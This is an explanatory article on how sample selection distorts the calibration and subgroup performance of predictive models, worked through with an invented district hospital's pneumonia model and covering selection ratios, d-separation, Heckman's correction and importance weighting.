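# How sample selection distorts the calibration and subgroup performance of predictive models

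## Predicted probabilities, calibration and selected data

A predictive model estimates a probability from the recorded features of a case, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient has a disease. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know, then test it on other cases from the same records. These cases are rarely a random sample of the people the model is meant for. A bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it lent to, and a hospital confirms diagnoses mostly in the people it examined. Statisticians call this filtering "selection". It can make predicted probabilities inaccurate, or make accurate ones appear inaccurate, often by different amounts in different groups.

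Suppose a district hospital builds a model to estimate whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia. The hospital fits the model to data from patients it admitted, whose chest X-rays showed whether they had pneumonia, and then gives the model to every family doctor in the district. We can describe this case with five symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| X, covariates | The features of a case | Age, smoking, temperature, blood oxygen |
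| Y, outcome | The binary result to predict | 1 for pneumonia, 0 for none |
| A, group | The subgroup a case belongs to | Town or villages |
| R, score | The model's predicted probability | A number from 0 to 1 |
| S, selection indicator | 1 for cases that enter the data, 0 for the rest | 1 for patients the hospital admitted |

The source population is the cases with S = 1, here the admitted patients. The target population is everyone the model should serve, here all residents who see a doctor about a cough, whether or not they are admitted.

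The hospital is invented, but its situation is common. Many COVID-19 studies drew their patients from hospital wards, although only about 15 per cent of cases, the most severe, needed hospital care, according to *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) used the records of a single US hospital as their source population and All of Us, a US research programme with over 600,000 participants, as their target. They treat All of Us as nationally representative, which is generous because its participants volunteered. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that people who join scientific studies are disproportionately educated, health-conscious and non-smoking.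 The data used to represent a target population have usually undergone some selection too.

### Selection in training data and in test data

Suppose 1,000 residents with a cough share the same recorded features, and 50 of them have pneumonia, so the right prediction for the district is 0.05. The hospital admits 40 of the 50 with pneumonia and 160 of the other 950. Of its 200 admitted patients, 40 have pneumonia, so a model that fits these data well predicts 0.20.

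If the hospital tests that model on held-out admitted patients, about one in five of those with a score of 0.20 will have pneumonia, and the model will look well calibrated. The test cannot detect the error because selection affected both the training data and the test data. A test on a random sample of residents would show that the score is four times too high. Conversely, a model fitted to a survey of the whole district correctly returns 0.05, but a test on admitted patients would make that score look four times too low.

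Griffith and colleagues describe an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A model developed in London to predict positive tests should perform well in the North East of England if people in both places get tested for similar reasons. But it will underperform if it is used to predict who has the disease in the whole population, including people who haven't been tested.

Selection changes who gets into the records but leaves the population as it is. If the hospital instead buys a new scanner, or its patient population ages, the process that generates the data has changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls this dataset shift.

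### Calibration and ranking

A model's scores are calibrated if, for every score r it returns, a fraction r of the cases given that score have the outcome: P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r. In an example adapted from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), ten cases all score 0.7 and seven turn out positive, so the score is perfectly calibrated for those ten. Calibration is a property of a set of cases and doesn't determine the outcome of any one of them. It also depends on the population. The 0.20 above is calibrated among admitted patients but miscalibrated in the district.

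The calibration curve plots the observed frequency P(Y = 1 | R = r) against r, and for a calibrated model it runs along the diagonal. The expected calibration error, ECE = E|P(Y = 1 | R) − R|, is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how many cases receive each score. Models seldom return the same score twice, so analysts usually sort scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with the frequency of the outcome there. Opposite errors inside a bin can then cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose one bin holds 100 patients with a score of 0.15, of whom 25 have pneumonia, and 100 with a score of 0.25, of whom 15 have it. The bin's average score and its pneumonia rate are both 0.20, so its measured error is zero even though both scores are off by 0.10.

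Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well a model's scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if two of ten patients have pneumonia and a model gives those two 0.6 and the other eight 0.4, the AUROC is 1. But everyone at 0.6 is ill and nobody at 0.4 is, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the scores add up to 4.4 expected cases when there are 2. A model that gave all ten patients 0.2 would be calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would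 not help a doctor tell which patients have pneumonia.

In the emergency-department study *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality*, a model based on blood tests discriminated well but overestimated the risk of death within 30 days in a validation cohort of 5,738 patients. It gave 821 of them a predicted risk of 10 to 25 per cent, but 8.0 per cent of those patients died. After the researchers recalibrated the model, 365 patients were in that range, and 15.1 per cent of them died.

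### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated for the district as a whole while its scores run too high in the town and too low in the villages. Subgroup calibration rules this out by requiring P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r in every group. Sufficiency, written Y ⊥ A | R ("Y is independent of A given R"), is weaker. It requires only that the outcome be equally frequent in every group at any given score, even if that frequency differs from the score. The scores in this table satisfy sufficiency but are not calibrated.

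| Score | Town: patients | Town: with pneumonia | Villages: patients | Villages: with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 0.6 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

A score of 0.6 means a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia in both places. Halving every score would make the model calibrated in both. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that such a repair always exists under sufficiency. Each score then corresponds to a single outcome frequency shared by all groups, and replacing the score with that frequency calibrates the model in every group. The hospital needs frequencies from the whole district to do this, but it has only those of its admitted patients.

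Separation swaps the roles of score and outcome. Among cases with the same outcome, scores must have the same distribution in every group (R ⊥ A | Y). The scores in the table do not meet this condition. Among people with pneumonia, 30 of the 70 townspeople (43 per cent) score 0.6, compared with 30 of the 40 villagers (75 per cent). Halving the scores does not change these percentages, so separation still fails.

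No set of scores could satisfy both subgroup calibration and separation in this district, short of perfect prediction. In each group, π is the share of cases that have the outcome, m₁ is the average score among those cases and m₀ is the average among the rest. Subgroup calibration makes the group's average score equal to π, so π = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, which rearranges to π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁). Separation makes m₁ and m₀ the same in every group, so π would also have to be the same, but it is 14 per cent in the town and 20 per cent in the villages. The only exception is a model that never errs, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) traces the general incompatibility of sufficiency and separation to papers published in 2017.

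Researchers disagree about which property a risk score should have. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects separation as a standard because a score can violate it despite being calibrated in each group, with equal AUROC in each. The table shows nearly such a case, with an AUROC of 0.63 in the town and 0.66 in the villages. Barocas and colleagues answer that separation draws attention to who is harmed by misclassification. This is a fair point about decisions, but subgroup calibration is the relevant test of whether a predicted probability is correct.

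That test is harder to interpret in small groups. The ECE averages absolute values, so chance errors in either direction increase it. In an illustration from *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026), the true error at one point of the calibration curve is 0.010, but its expected estimate is 0.025. When the true error is zero, the expected estimate is about 0.8 standard errors. At a score of 0.2, that is 0.064 with 25 patients and 0.0064 with 2,500. A small sample of villagers could therefore look ten times worse calibrated than a large sample of townspeople, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

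### Group-blind and group-aware models

Theorists separate the effects of selection from those of noise and poor fitting by studying the Bayes-optimal model, which returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs in the population that supplied its data. This probability is P(Y = 1 | X) for a group-blind model, which uses only X, and P(Y = 1 | X, A) for a group-aware model, which uses both X and A. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call these the population and subgroup Bayes-optimal models, respectively.

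The group-aware version is calibrated in every group of its own population. The group-blind version returns an average over groups, weighted by how common each group is among people with those features. Suppose that at some value of X, 10 per cent of townspeople and 20 per cent of villagers have pneumonia, and three-quarters of the patients with that X live in the town. The group-blind model returns 12.5 per cent, which is too high for the town and much too low for the villages. The two versions agree if the group carries no further information about the outcome once X is known. They also agree, as Pfohl and colleagues observe, if X identifies the group, for instance through a postcode, because the average then has in effect only one term.

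Actual models fall short of this ideal, but Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a score whose average loss is close to that of the group-aware Bayes-optimal model must also be close to satisfying subgroup calibration and sufficiency. The converse is false, since giving every resident their group's average satisfies both properties but gives a doctor almost no information about the individual patient. The guarantee also applies only to the population from which the data were drawn. A model trained only on admitted patients can at best learn P(Y = 1 | X, A, S = 1), the probability among the admitted. For the thousand residents above, that probability was 0.20, but the district needed 0.05.

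### Causal direction and the arrow into S

Some of the hospital's features, such as age and smoking, help to cause pneumonia, while others, such as fever and low blood oxygen, result from it. Predicting an outcome from its causes is called causal prediction, and predicting it from its effects is called anticausal. For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A radiologist who outlines a tumour on a scan would draw a different outline if the scan were altered, so that task is causal. A biopsy result would stay the same, so detecting biopsy-confirmed melanoma from skin images is anticausal. The test is harder to apply in some cases, such as when a diagnosis in a radiology report may rest on blood tests as well as on the scan.

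A causal graph shows such assumptions as a diagram, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect. Selection appears as one or more arrows into S. There is an arrow from X if doctors admit older patients more readily, from Y if pneumonia itself brings people to the hospital, and from A if villagers live too far away to come. The effect of selection on a model depends on which of these arrows are present. Missing arrows are also assumptions. Drawing an arrow into S from X alone means assuming that, among patients with the same features, the hospital admits those with and without pneumonia at the same rate, which was not true of the thousand residents above.

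### How groups differ without any selection

The town and the villages may differ even in complete data. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple patterns, two for each causal direction. They attribute the differences to unobserved factors that vary between groups, such as housing or air quality, and do not treat group membership as a direct cause of X or Y.

| Pattern | Direction | What differs between groups | What stays the same | In the district |
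|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Causal | Distribution of X | Chance of Y at each X | Villagers are older, and age carries the same risk everywhere |
| Outcome shift | Causal | Chance of Y at each X | Distribution of X | Ages match, but damp housing raises the villagers' risk |
| Label shift | Anticausal | Prevalence of Y | Distribution of X given Y | Pneumonia is commoner in the villages, with the same signs |
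| Presentation shift | Anticausal | Distribution of X given Y | Prevalence of Y | Pneumonia is equally common, but villagers with it have lower blood oxygen |

Real groups can combine these four kinds of shift. Only covariate shift ensures that a group-blind Bayes-optimal model satisfies sufficiency. Label shift shows how sufficiency can fail. In the simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, a single feature follows a bell curve centred on 1 in people with the outcome and on −1 in people without it, in both groups, but the prevalence is 50 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in the other. A feature value of 0 is equally likely with or without the outcome, so the right probability at that value is the group's prevalence, 0.5 or 0.1. The two groups are the same size, so a group-blind model returns 0.3 for everyone at that value. Its scores do satisfy separation, because they depend only on X, which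 has the same distribution in both groups once Y is fixed. Adding A to the inputs restores sufficiency but gives up separation.

Average performance can differ between groups under all four patterns, even for a Bayes-optimal model. Under covariate shift, a group with many patients whose true risk is near 0.5 will have a larger average loss than a group whose risks are near 0.05, even though every predicted risk is correct. A gap in loss or AUROC between town and villages is therefore weak evidence of either a bad model or selection. Reweighting the population to resemble the villagers before comparing the two can show whether a known difference accounts for the gap. Selection complicates this comparison because it can create the same patterns in the records. For example, if a hospital admits villagers only when they are gravely ill, pneumonia may be more common among its village patients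 than among its town patients, even if the disease is equally common in both places.

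## Which variables drive selection

In a causal graph, arrows into S can come from the features X, the outcome Y and the group A, which gives eight combinations, including no arrows.

| Arrows into S | Example | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | Researchers draw residents by lot from the district register | 1 |
| X | The hospital admits patients with low blood oxygen more readily | 1 |
| A | Town clinics share all their records, village clinics only a third | 1 |
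| X and A | The hospital favours older patients, most of all those from the villages | 1 |
| Y | A study enrols everyone with pneumonia and one in ten of the rest | 10 |
| Y and A | The same study, but it misses half the villagers with pneumonia | 10 in the town, 5 in the villages |
| Y and X | The same study, but it enrols one in five of the over-65s without pneumonia | 10 up to age 65, 5 above |
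| Y, X and A | People report their coughs through an app, and illness prompts young townspeople most | Varies with age and place |

The selection ratio is the chance of selection for a case with the outcome divided by the chance for a case with the same model inputs but without the outcome. The table gives the ratio for a group-aware model.

The design in the fifth row is a case-control study, in which epidemiologists choose the ratio of cases to controls. Selection can also depend on the outcome without anyone planning it. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, warn that researchers can never safely assume that willingness to volunteer is unrelated to the outcome, for instance when the outcome is income.

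### The odds identity

The selection ratio determines how far the probabilities in the selected data depart from the true ones. Let z stand for the values of the model's inputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each outcome among selected cases:

P(Y = 1 | z, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, z) × P(Y = 1 | z) / P(S = 1 | z)

P(Y = 0 | z, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, z) × P(Y = 0 | z) / P(S = 1 | z)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(S = 1 | z), the overall chance of selection. What remains is an equation between odds, where the odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur:

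odds in the selected data = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, z) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, z)

The last factor is the selection ratio. Among the thousand residents in the previous section, 50 had pneumonia and 950 did not, so the true odds of pneumonia were 1 to 19. The hospital admitted 40 of the 50 (80 per cent) and 160 of the 950 (16.8 per cent), so the selection ratio was 4.75. Multiplying 1/19 by 4.75 gives odds of 0.25, which correspond to the probability of 0.20 that the model learned.

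*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) gives the underlying equations for any number of outcome classes. It credits the formula that recovers the true probabilities to *Binary Classification under Sample Selection Bias* (Hein, 2008). Anyone who knows the ratio can undo the distortion by dividing by it. But Tasche notes that estimating the selection probabilities for each class requires the outcomes of the unselected cases, which are usually unavailable. The hospital, for example, doesn't know which of the 800 residents it turned away had pneumonia. A case-control study avoids this problem if its designers know what fraction of each class they enrolled.

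### Ratios that are equal to 1, constant or varying

If the ratio is 1 at every z, the outcome probabilities given the features are the same in the selected data as in the target population, and a Bayes-optimal model fitted to the selected data is calibrated in that population. The overall rate of selection doesn't matter. If a hospital admits 2 per cent of patients with a given set of features, whether or not they have pneumonia, it has less data but the probabilities aren't distorted. Tasche also proves the converse, that the probabilities stay the same only if selection and outcome are independent given the features.

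If the ratio is a constant other than 1, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds in the selected data = true log-odds + log(selection ratio)

Every case's log-odds then move by the same amount, although the probabilities do not. With a ratio of 4.75, the shift is 1.56.

| True probability | Probability in the selected data |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
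| 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

Selection on the outcome distorts uncertain predictions most. It multiplies the odds by a positive number, which leaves probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged because their odds are zero or infinite. This is why, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning notes, a change in how common each outcome is can leave P(Y | X) intact if the features completely determine the outcome.

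When the ratio varies, selection distorts risk more for some people than for others. In the study that misses half the villagers with pneumonia, a true risk of 10 per cent becomes 53 per cent for a patient from the town and 36 per cent for one from the villages. A model fitted to these data would learn a difference between the two places that does not exist. One mechanism in the simulation by Pfohl and colleagues instead under-selects cases with the outcome. It keeps half of them in one group and a quarter in the other, along with 80 per cent of the cases without the outcome in both groups. The ratios are 0.625 and 0.3125, so a true probability of 0.50 becomes 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second.

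The ratio can be constant even with two arrows into S. Suppose the study enrols villagers with pneumonia as reliably as townspeople with pneumonia, but a clerk then loses a third of all village files, whatever the diagnosis. The loss multiplies a villager's chance of selection by two-thirds, with or without pneumonia, so it cancels from the ratio, which stays at 10 in both places. In general, the ratio is constant whenever the chance of selection is the product of one factor that depends on the inputs and another that depends on the outcome. Tasche studies this case under the name "factorizable joint shift". Whether the distortion is uneven therefore depends on whether the outcome changes the chance of selection by the same factor for everyone, which can't be read from the arrows alone.

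### The separation rule

A causal graph can establish that the ratio is 1 without any numbers. The test, called d-separation, involves checking every path between S and Y, where a path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point.

- An input blocks a path that runs through it as an intermediate step (Y → X → S) or as a common cause (Y ← X → S).
- A collider, which is a variable where two arrows of the path meet head to head, blocks the path unless the collider or one of its effects is an input.

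The inputs d-separate S from Y if they leave no open path between the two. Pfohl and colleagues state that a Bayes-optimal model fitted to selected data carries over to the target population if its inputs d-separate S from Y. This holds because d-separation guarantees that S and Y are independent given z. Cases with and without the outcome then have the same chance of selection at each z, so the ratio is 1.

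An arrow straight from Y into S always fails the test, because no variable between them can block it. But an indirect effect of the outcome on selection may still pass. In an example from Castro and colleagues, doctors refer a patient for biopsy only if an image of the skin lesion looks suspicious. Melanoma changes how a lesion looks, so it will be far more common among biopsied lesions than among lesions in general. But if melanoma affects selection only through the image, because doctors rely on the image alone, a model that uses the image can learn the right probability for each lesion.

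Separation is sufficient but not necessary for a ratio of 1, because effects along open paths can cancel. Pneumonia might bring some patients to the hospital by causing chest pain and keep others away by leaving them too weak to travel. If the two effects were equal in size, the ratio would be 1 despite two open paths. If the hospital then sent out more ambulances, weakness would keep fewer patients away and the ratio would no longer be 1.

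The rule also assumes that the graph is right, including the arrows it leaves out, and data give little help in checking this. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, by Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, notes that researchers can rarely detect selection bias in either experiments or observational studies, and that randomising a treatment does not remove it. The paper gives graphical conditions for recovering conditional probabilities from selected data. These conditions are complete, meaning that where they fail, no method can recover the probability from the selected data and the graph alone.

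Positivity is a separate requirement. If the hospital never admits anyone under 40, its data contain no evidence about younger patients, so any prediction for them is an extrapolation. The model must also fit well. Even if the ratio is 1 at each value of X, it may not be 1 at each score, because a poor model can give the same score to patients with different risks, and selection can change the mix of patients who share that score.

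### How the model's inputs change the class

Y can drive selection even though the hospital's doctors do not know who has pneumonia when they decide whom to admit. Suppose they go by chest pain, which they never record. Among patients with the same recorded features, 75 per cent of those with pneumonia have chest pain, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The hospital admits 90 per cent of patients with chest pain and 10 per cent of those without it.

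The hospital therefore admits 70 per cent of the patients with pneumonia (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 14 per cent of the rest (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). The selection ratio is 5, so a true risk of 5 per cent becomes 21 per cent in the data. For a model that doesn't include chest pain, the result is the same as if the hospital had selected directly on pneumonia. If the doctors start recording chest pain and the model uses it, the ratio becomes 1 among patients with the same chest pain status. The model can then learn a risk of 44 per cent for patients with chest pain and 1.4 per cent for those without it, which are the correct figures for the whole district. The class of selection has changed from Y to X, although the admissions policy is the same.

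An unrecorded variable causes no trouble if it is unrelated to the outcome once the inputs are known. If the hospital admits more patients on days when it has spare beds, and pneumonia is equally common on other days, the ratio is still 1.

Selection on the group similarly distorts the estimates of a group-blind model. Of the earlier patients with the same X, three-quarters come from the town, where the risk is 10 per cent, and the rest from the villages, where it is 20 per cent, so their average risk is 12.5 per cent. Suppose there are 400 of these patients, and the hospital admits half the townspeople and a tenth of the villagers, regardless of illness. It then has 150 townspeople, 15 with pneumonia, and 10 villagers, 2 with pneumonia. A group-aware model still estimates 10 and 20 per cent. A group-blind model estimates 17/160, or 10.6 per cent, which is too low for the district as a whole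 and further from the villagers' true risk than 12.5 per cent was.

The average was already wrong for both groups, and selection only changed its weights. Selection would do no harm if the town and villages had the same risk at each X, or if X identified where a patient lived. Pfohl and colleagues work out which fairness properties still hold under each mechanism for both kinds of model.

Adding inputs usually helps, but it can also open a path between S and Y. Suppose frail people are more prone to pneumonia, car owners are more likely to reach the hospital, and frailty and car ownership are unrelated. A model that uses neither has a ratio of 1. Suppose the model then includes the number of times a patient saw a doctor last year, which is higher for frail people and for car owners. This number is a collider. Among patients with many visits, those with a car tend to be less frail, because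 having a car partly explains their visits. These less frail patients are overrepresented in the hospital's data, so the data understate the risk for patients with many visits. Adding car ownership to the model would block the path again.

### History and competing names

Economists encountered the problem of the unrecorded variable before machine-learning researchers did. Heckman (*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, 1977 working paper, published 1979) considers wages, which economists observe only for people who work. He writes one equation for the wage and another for whether a person enters the sample, each with an error term for unobserved influences. If the two errors are independent, a regression on the selected sample estimates the relationship in the population. If they are correlated, as they would be if unmeasured ambition raised both wages and the chance of working,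 the regression is biased as though it had left out a variable. Factors that affect only selection can then appear to affect the outcome. For example, having children may seem to lower women's wages even if it affects only whether they work.

Heckman's remedy estimates each person's chance of selection and adds a term computed from that chance to the regression. It assumes that the errors are jointly normal. In a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, the method gave evidence of selection bias in estimates of how much women work, but little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wage.

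Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the subject to machine learning and credited Heckman with the insight that an estimated probability of selection can correct a model. She distinguished four cases: selection that depends on neither the features nor the label, on the features alone, on the label alone, or on both. She considered selection on the features alone the most important case for classifiers, provided that the inputs include every variable that affects selection. Econometricians usually assume the fourth case because they want to know how an outcome depends on particular variables, so they leave variables that affect only selection out of the equation. A developer who only wants accurate predictions can include them. This works when the records contain those variables, but decision-makers often rely on unrecorded information.

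Other fields have their own names for the same mechanisms.

| Arrows into S | Missing-data statistics | Dataset shift | Castro and colleagues | Sampling design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Missing completely at random | None | Random selection | Independent sampling |
| X | Missing at random | Covariate shift | Image selection | Stratified sampling |
| Y | Not missing at random | Prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift | Target selection | Case-control |
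| X and Y | Not missing at random | No settled name | Joint selection | Case-control matched on X |

The shift names here describe differences between the selected cases and the target population, whereas the previous section used "covariate shift" and "label shift" for differences between groups. None of these schemes has a separate category for A, which is another feature in a group-aware model and an unseen variable in a group-blind one.

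Terms from missing-data statistics only partly fit sample selection. Zadrozny equates selection on features with "missing at random", the statistical term for gaps that depend only on observed values. The term fits a bank that keeps the application forms of people it rejected, since only their repayment outcomes are missing, but not a hospital that has no record of the people it never saw, because their features are missing too. Castro and colleagues therefore use "missingness" when part of a record is missing and "selection" when the whole record is.

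Researchers agree even less about what "selection bias" means. For most of her paper, Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" to mean only selection on features. Castro and colleagues apply "selection bias" to the joint case. They classify image selection as population shift if researchers chose scans for their anatomy, and as acquisition shift if they chose them for their quality. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) treats covariate shift as a very special case of sample selection bias. Didelez and colleagues add that some econometricians also use "selection bias" for the non-random assignment of people to treatments, which epidemiologists call confounding.

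Naming a shift only by the distribution that changed can hide its cause. In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) reduce the machine-learning catalogues of shifts to covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. Concept shift usually means a change in P(Y | X), but selection on the outcome also changes P(Y | X) in the records, even when the disease and its symptoms have not changed. A developer who calls this change concept shift might look for a new strain of pneumonia when the cause is the admissions policy.

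Tasche reports a rule of thumb that can also mislead. Under this rule, methods for covariate shift apply when the features cause the outcome, and methods for prior probability shift apply when the outcome causes the features. With selected data, the variables that drive selection matter more than the causal direction between features and outcome. Melanoma causes a lesion's appearance, so the rule would lead to methods for prior probability shift, but selecting lesions for biopsy by their appearance produces covariate shift.

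## Selection on covariates

Suppose the district hospital collects its training data at a walk-in X-ray clinic up two flights of stairs. Of 2,000 residents with a cough, 1,000 are under 75 and have a 10 per cent risk of pneumonia, and 1,000 are 75 or older and have a 50 per cent risk. The clinic sees 900 of the younger residents but only 100 of the older ones, who struggle with the stairs.

| Age | Risk | In the district | At the clinic | With pneumonia at the clinic |
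|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 0.1 | 1,000 (50%) | 900 (90%) | 90 |
| 75 or older | 0.5 | 1,000 (50%) | 100 (10%) | 50 |

Within each age band, patients with pneumonia are as likely to reach the clinic as patients without it. Selection therefore depends only on age, which is a simple case of the mechanism Pfohl and colleagues call S_X in their simulation.

### Calibration holds while average performance changes

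A model that uses the age band learns risks of 0.1 and 0.5 from the clinic's records, and both are correct for the district. In both places, a tenth of the patients who score 0.1 have pneumonia, and so do half of those who score 0.5. The same holds for any number of features. Selection on X changes only how common each kind of case is, so if every score equals the true risk given X, all cases with a score of r still have a true risk of r.

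Average performance does depend on the mix of younger and older patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A patient whose true risk and predicted risk are both p contributes p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) on average. This is 0.09 for the younger patients and 0.25 for the older ones.

- At the clinic, the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.106.
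- In the district, it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17.

The score is 60 per cent worse in the district, although every prediction is right, because the district has more older patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict. The mix of patients can also change the measured AUROC. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows that under this kind of selection, the average loss in the target population equals the loss expected at each patient's features, averaged over the target's patients. The hospital could therefore have forecast the 0.17 from clinic data and a list of residents' ages, without X-raying anyone else.

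### When the model cannot see age

If the model has no access to age, it predicts the clinic's overall rate for everyone, 140/1,000 = 0.14. The district's rate is 600/2,000 = 0.30, so the model's predictions are less than half of what they should be on average, even though the admissions process is the same as before. A test at the clinic would not reveal this, because a prediction of 0.14 is perfectly calibrated there.

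The selection ratio explains the change. The clinic saw 140 of the 600 patients with pneumonia (23 per cent) and 860 of the 1,400 without it (61 per cent), so the ratio is 0.38 for a model without age as a predictor, compared with 1 for the model that included age. More records from the same clinic would not help, because they would still give 0.14.

Age affects both pneumonia and selection here, but omitting a variable that the disease affects, like the chest pain in the previous section, can cause the same problem. *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) shows that an ordinary logistic regression on selected data is biased when the disease affects an omitted variable that in turn affects selection.

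The error is largest in groups with many older people. Suppose 1,000 of the patients live in the villages and 1,000 in the town, and 800 of the villagers and 200 of the townspeople are 75 or older. The true rates are 42 per cent in the villages and 18 per cent in the town, so a score of 0.14 is too low by 0.28 for villagers and by 0.04 for townspeople. Adding where patients live to the model, but not their age, corrects only part of this error. The clinic saw 260 villagers, 58 of them with pneumonia, so the model gives villagers a score of 0.22. That is still too low because the stairs kept older villagers away more than younger ones, and a model without age can't adjust for this.

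### Importance weighting

If the hospital knows patients' ages but wants a model that works without them, it can use age to weight the training data.

1. Estimate the chance of selection at each age. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, divide the number of selected cases with given features by the number in an unlabelled data set that stands for the target. This gives 900/1,000 = 0.9 for younger patients and 100/1,000 = 0.1 for older ones.
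2. Give each selected case the weight P(S = 1)/P(S = 1 | x). The clinic saw half of all patients, so the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5.
3. Fit the model by minimising the weighted average of the loss.

After weighting, the 900 younger patients count as 500 and so do the 100 older ones, which matches the district. By Bayes' rule, selection multiplies the frequency of each x by P(S = 1 | x)/P(S = 1), and the weight cancels this factor. The outcome has the same probability at each x in both populations, so the expected weighted loss at the clinic equals the expected loss in the district. The weights are inverse probability weights multiplied by the constant P(S = 1), which does not affect the fitted model.

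The weighted model without age returns 0.30, which is the correct average for the district but 0.12 too low for the villages and 0.12 too high for the town. A weighted group-aware model returns the correct averages of 0.42 for the villages and 0.18 for the town, although neither is right for an individual whose age the doctor knows. Using age as an input is better when possible.

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few cases account for much of the total weight. Statisticians often measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. For the clinic's 1,000 records it is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360, 36 per cent of the original size. If the clinic had seen only 10 older patients and the same 900 younger ones, each older patient would have a weight of 45.5, and the effective size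 would be about 4 per cent of the records.

The weights also require information about people who are not in the data. Kundu and colleagues point out that this information has to come from an outside source, either as individual records from a random sample of the same population or as summary statistics about it. Du and Wu allow for errors in the estimated selection probabilities by fitting the model to the worst case within a range around each estimate.

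### Models too simple for the true relationship

A model can also fail when it has the right inputs but can't represent how they relate to the outcome. Suppose the hospital splits the younger patients into two equal bands, each with a risk of 0.1, and fits a straight line across the three bands by least squares. No straight line can match the true risk, which is flat across the two younger bands and then jumps in the oldest.

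| Age | Share at clinic | Share in district | True risk | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 45% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50 to 74 | 45% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 75 or older | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The unweighted line fits best where the clinic has most of its patients and underestimates the risk of the oldest age band by 0.19. If the younger patients in each place divide evenly between the two lower bands, the average prediction is 0.27 in the villages, where the true rate is 0.42, and 0.16 in the town, where the true rate is 0.18. The town's predictions are nearly right on average because most townspeople belong to the age bands that make up most of the data.

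Weighting improves the predictions for the oldest patients and worsens them for everyone else. The district's expected Brier score improves overall, falling from 0.190 to 0.177, but the weighted model gives patients aged 50 to 74 a predicted risk two and a half times their true risk. A model with a separate risk for each age band would reach an expected Brier score of 0.17 without any weights.

These results follow a general pattern that statisticians have known since Shimodaira's 2000 paper. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, unweighted maximum likelihood finds the parameters that best fit the training distribution, and these can be far from the best ones for the target distribution. If the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, the same parameters are best for both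 distributions and weighting is unnecessary.

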